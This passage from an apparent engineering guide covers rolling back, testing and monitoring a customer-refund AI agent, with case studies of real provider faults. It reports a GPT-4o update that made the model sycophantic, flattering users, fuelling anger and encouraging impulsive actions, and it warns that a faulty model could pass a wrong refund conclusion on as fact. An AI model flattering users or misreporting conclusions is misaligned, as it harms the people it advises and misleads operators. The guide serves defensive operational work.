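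OpenAI's list doesn't always seem to follow that policy. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later. In a thread title on OpenAI's developer forum, a poster complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

A company can also remove a model from its app long before removing it from the API. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but made no change to the API at the time. Users in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset*, a thread on the same forum, report losing access to GPT-5.3-Codex on 2 June, six days after an announcement. That model is due to stay in the API until April 2027.

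The manifest should therefore include the model to roll back to and its earliest retirement date. OpenAI's Models API has a `shutdown_date` field that a program can check every day. For Anthropic, the operator can check the published list of retirement dates. Once a provider announces a date for the rollback model, the operator needs to test a replacement for it, even if the agent is working well.

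### Trying a change on a small share of traffic

When the operator chooses to change a model or prompt, it can first give the new version to a small share of customers, which is often called a canary release. It should assign whole conversations to one version so that a refund, for example, doesn't start on one model and finish on another. Both versions should run at the same time, because if both get worse on the same day, the cause is probably something they share, such as the provider's servers.

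Small trials take time to reveal rare errors. If the refund agent handles 5,000 conversations a day and the new version gets 2% of them, it handles 100 a day. An error that occurs in one conversation out of 200 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 600 conversations, which would take six days. Engineers call this waiting time a soak period.

The trial also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran small trials before the failures described below, and both went on to release the changes.

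### Substitutes and stopping

If the old snapshot is gone, the next choice is a substitute that has already passed the agent's test cases. In the Codex thread, one user tried GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the same work as soon as the removal was announced, and reported a smooth change. Others complained that the newer models used three or four times as many tokens. These are anecdotes about personal subscriptions, but the complaints show why the operator should measure cost as well as quality.

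Replacing only the model ID can change the default settings without raising an error. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that when a request doesn't mention thinking, Claude Opus 5.5 reasons before it answers and Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't. A refund agent whose requests don't mention thinking would therefore lose this reasoning if it moved from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. The operator needs to test and approve the substitute model's settings along with its ID.

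The operator still needs this plan because Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't cover overloads or bad answers. If the fallback model has reached its own rate limit, Anthropic returns the refusal instead. The operator therefore needs enough capacity on the fallback model for the traffic it may suddenly receive.

If no tested model is available, the agent should stop handling payments, but it doesn't have to shut down completely. The operator can withdraw the refund tool, keep the order lookup and pass payment decisions to staff. An untested model that only answers questions about deliveries can't make payments, though it can still mislead a customer.

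### Changing models in the middle of a task

A rollback is simplest for new conversations, because an agent halfway through a refund, for example, has a history the restored model may not be able to use.

Recent Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the operator's code sends back with the next request. Anthropic says that only the same model or a newer one can read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. When a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to any other model, Anthropic drops the reasoning and the request still succeeds. A rollback usually moves to an older model, so it often loses the reasoning without an error.

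The older model still receives the messages and tool results, but not the previous model's reasons for calling tools. To detect the loss, the operator can turn on a feature that lists the dropped blocks. Anthropic gives `model_binding_mismatch` as the reason when the model taking over can't read them.

Restoring the system prompt mid-conversation can also cause an error on Fable 5.1, because each reasoning block is tied to the system prompt, tools and messages before it. If the operator changes the refund limit in the prompt from $500 back to $50, the next request fails on newer accounts. The operator can ask the API to drop the affected blocks instead, but Anthropic calls this a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of output tokens.

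Anthropic's alternative is to leave the original prompt alone and add a new system message with the corrected limit. The operator can withdraw a tool in a similar way. This avoids the error, but the wrong limit stays in the conversation. For a payment agent, it is safer to start a new conversation under the approved prompt:

1. Stop the agent from starting new tool calls.
2. Wait for any refund call in progress to finish, and record its result.
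3. Write a summary from the customer's messages, the tool results and the payment records.
4. Start a new conversation with the restored release and that summary.

The faulty model shouldn't write the summary. If it had decided that the customer was owed $500, it could pass that conclusion to the restored model as a fact. Notes that an agent saved to long-term memory during the fault can also influence later conversations, so the operator should set them aside until somebody has checked them.

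A rollback doesn't recover refunds that have already been paid, so the operator has to find the affected ones in its log and decide whether to reverse each one through the payment company. The operator also needs to prevent repeat refunds, since a model without its earlier reasoning may try to issue the same refund again. The refund tool can prevent this by refusing a second payment for the same order.

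### What the checks could have done in three real cases

| Change | Check that could have shown it | Earliest date | What a customer could restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update in ChatGPT | Test conversations that reveal flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | Nothing within ChatGPT |
| Claude routing fault | Statistical test of the endpoint | Most likely 29–31 August 2025 | Nothing; could change platform |
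| Claude text corruption | Search for unexpected characters | 25 August 2025 | Nothing; could change platform |
| Claude token-selection fault | Repeated task tests | Late August 2025 | Nothing; could change platform |
| Claude Code effort default | Settings hash | 4 March 2026 | The earlier effort level |
| Claude Code reasoning loss | Comparison of full requests | 26 March 2026 | Normal behaviour, by starting a new session |
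| Claude Code length limit | Run-time prompt hash | 16 April 2026 | Probably the previous software version |

Each date is the earliest on which that check could have worked. Nobody outside the companies is known to have run these checks at the time.

#### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o's responses sycophantic. They validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

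OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". None of its release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm but didn't remove the cause. On Monday it began returning to the previous model, which removed the cause but took longer, about 24 hours.

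ChatGPT users could do neither. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, so an API customer on a dated snapshot presumably kept the model it tested. A suitable test for the refund agent would give the model the same invalid claim in two versions, one from a calm customer and one from an angry customer. If the angry customer gets the refund more often, the model is too sycophantic.

#### Anthropic's faults in August 2025

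Anthropic began receiving complaints in early August but didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Complaints increased sharply on 29 August, and engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. By then the routing fault was more than three weeks old. It peaked two days later, when it affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

Task tests were poor at finding these faults because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A hash or model name would have matched throughout. A statistical test had a better chance near the peak, when an 800-request fingerprint would have included about 128 misrouted replies, compared with about six at the start. It is uncertain whether those replies differed enough to trigger an alarm.

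The text corruption was much easier to find. A few lines of code can search English replies for Thai or Chinese characters, and one match would have been good evidence of a fault unless the customer had used those characters first. Anthropic later added a similar test to its release process.

Rolling back the refund agent's prompt would not have fixed the faults. Moving to an older Claude model might not have helped either, because the faults affected several models. Running the same model on another platform would have worked better. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The text corruption didn't affect those platforms, and Anthropic says the token-selection fault didn't either.

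Even a customer that stayed might have benefited from starting a new conversation, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic started deploying the routing fix on 4 September and finished deploying it on Bedrock on 18 September.

#### Claude Code in spring 2026

All three 2026 changes appeared in the requests Claude Code sent, so an operator that captured and hashed those requests could have detected each change on its first day. Tests of the bare API would have missed them, because the API hadn't changed.

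The lower effort setting was the simplest to reverse. Users could choose a higher level themselves, though most kept the new default until Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April.

The reasoning fault affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code should have cleared old reasoning from these sessions once, but it did so more than once. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. A rollback that removes an agent's reasoning could cause similar problems.

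Each deletion also prevented Anthropic from reusing text it had already processed, so more input tokens went through at the full rate. A sudden fall in cached tokens could have alerted an operator to the fault even without a hash. Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the fault in its own tests. It released a fix on 10 April.

The length limit restricted Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final answer. A prompt hash would have shown that the prompt changed on 16 April, but not whether the new line did harm. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it tested the prompt with individual lines removed. It removed the line in a new software version on 20 April, so an operator could probably have avoided the line by going back to the version before it was added.

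Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. An operator that installs Claude Code updates automatically still depends on Anthropic's tests, but it can instead pin the version and update only after its own test cases pass.
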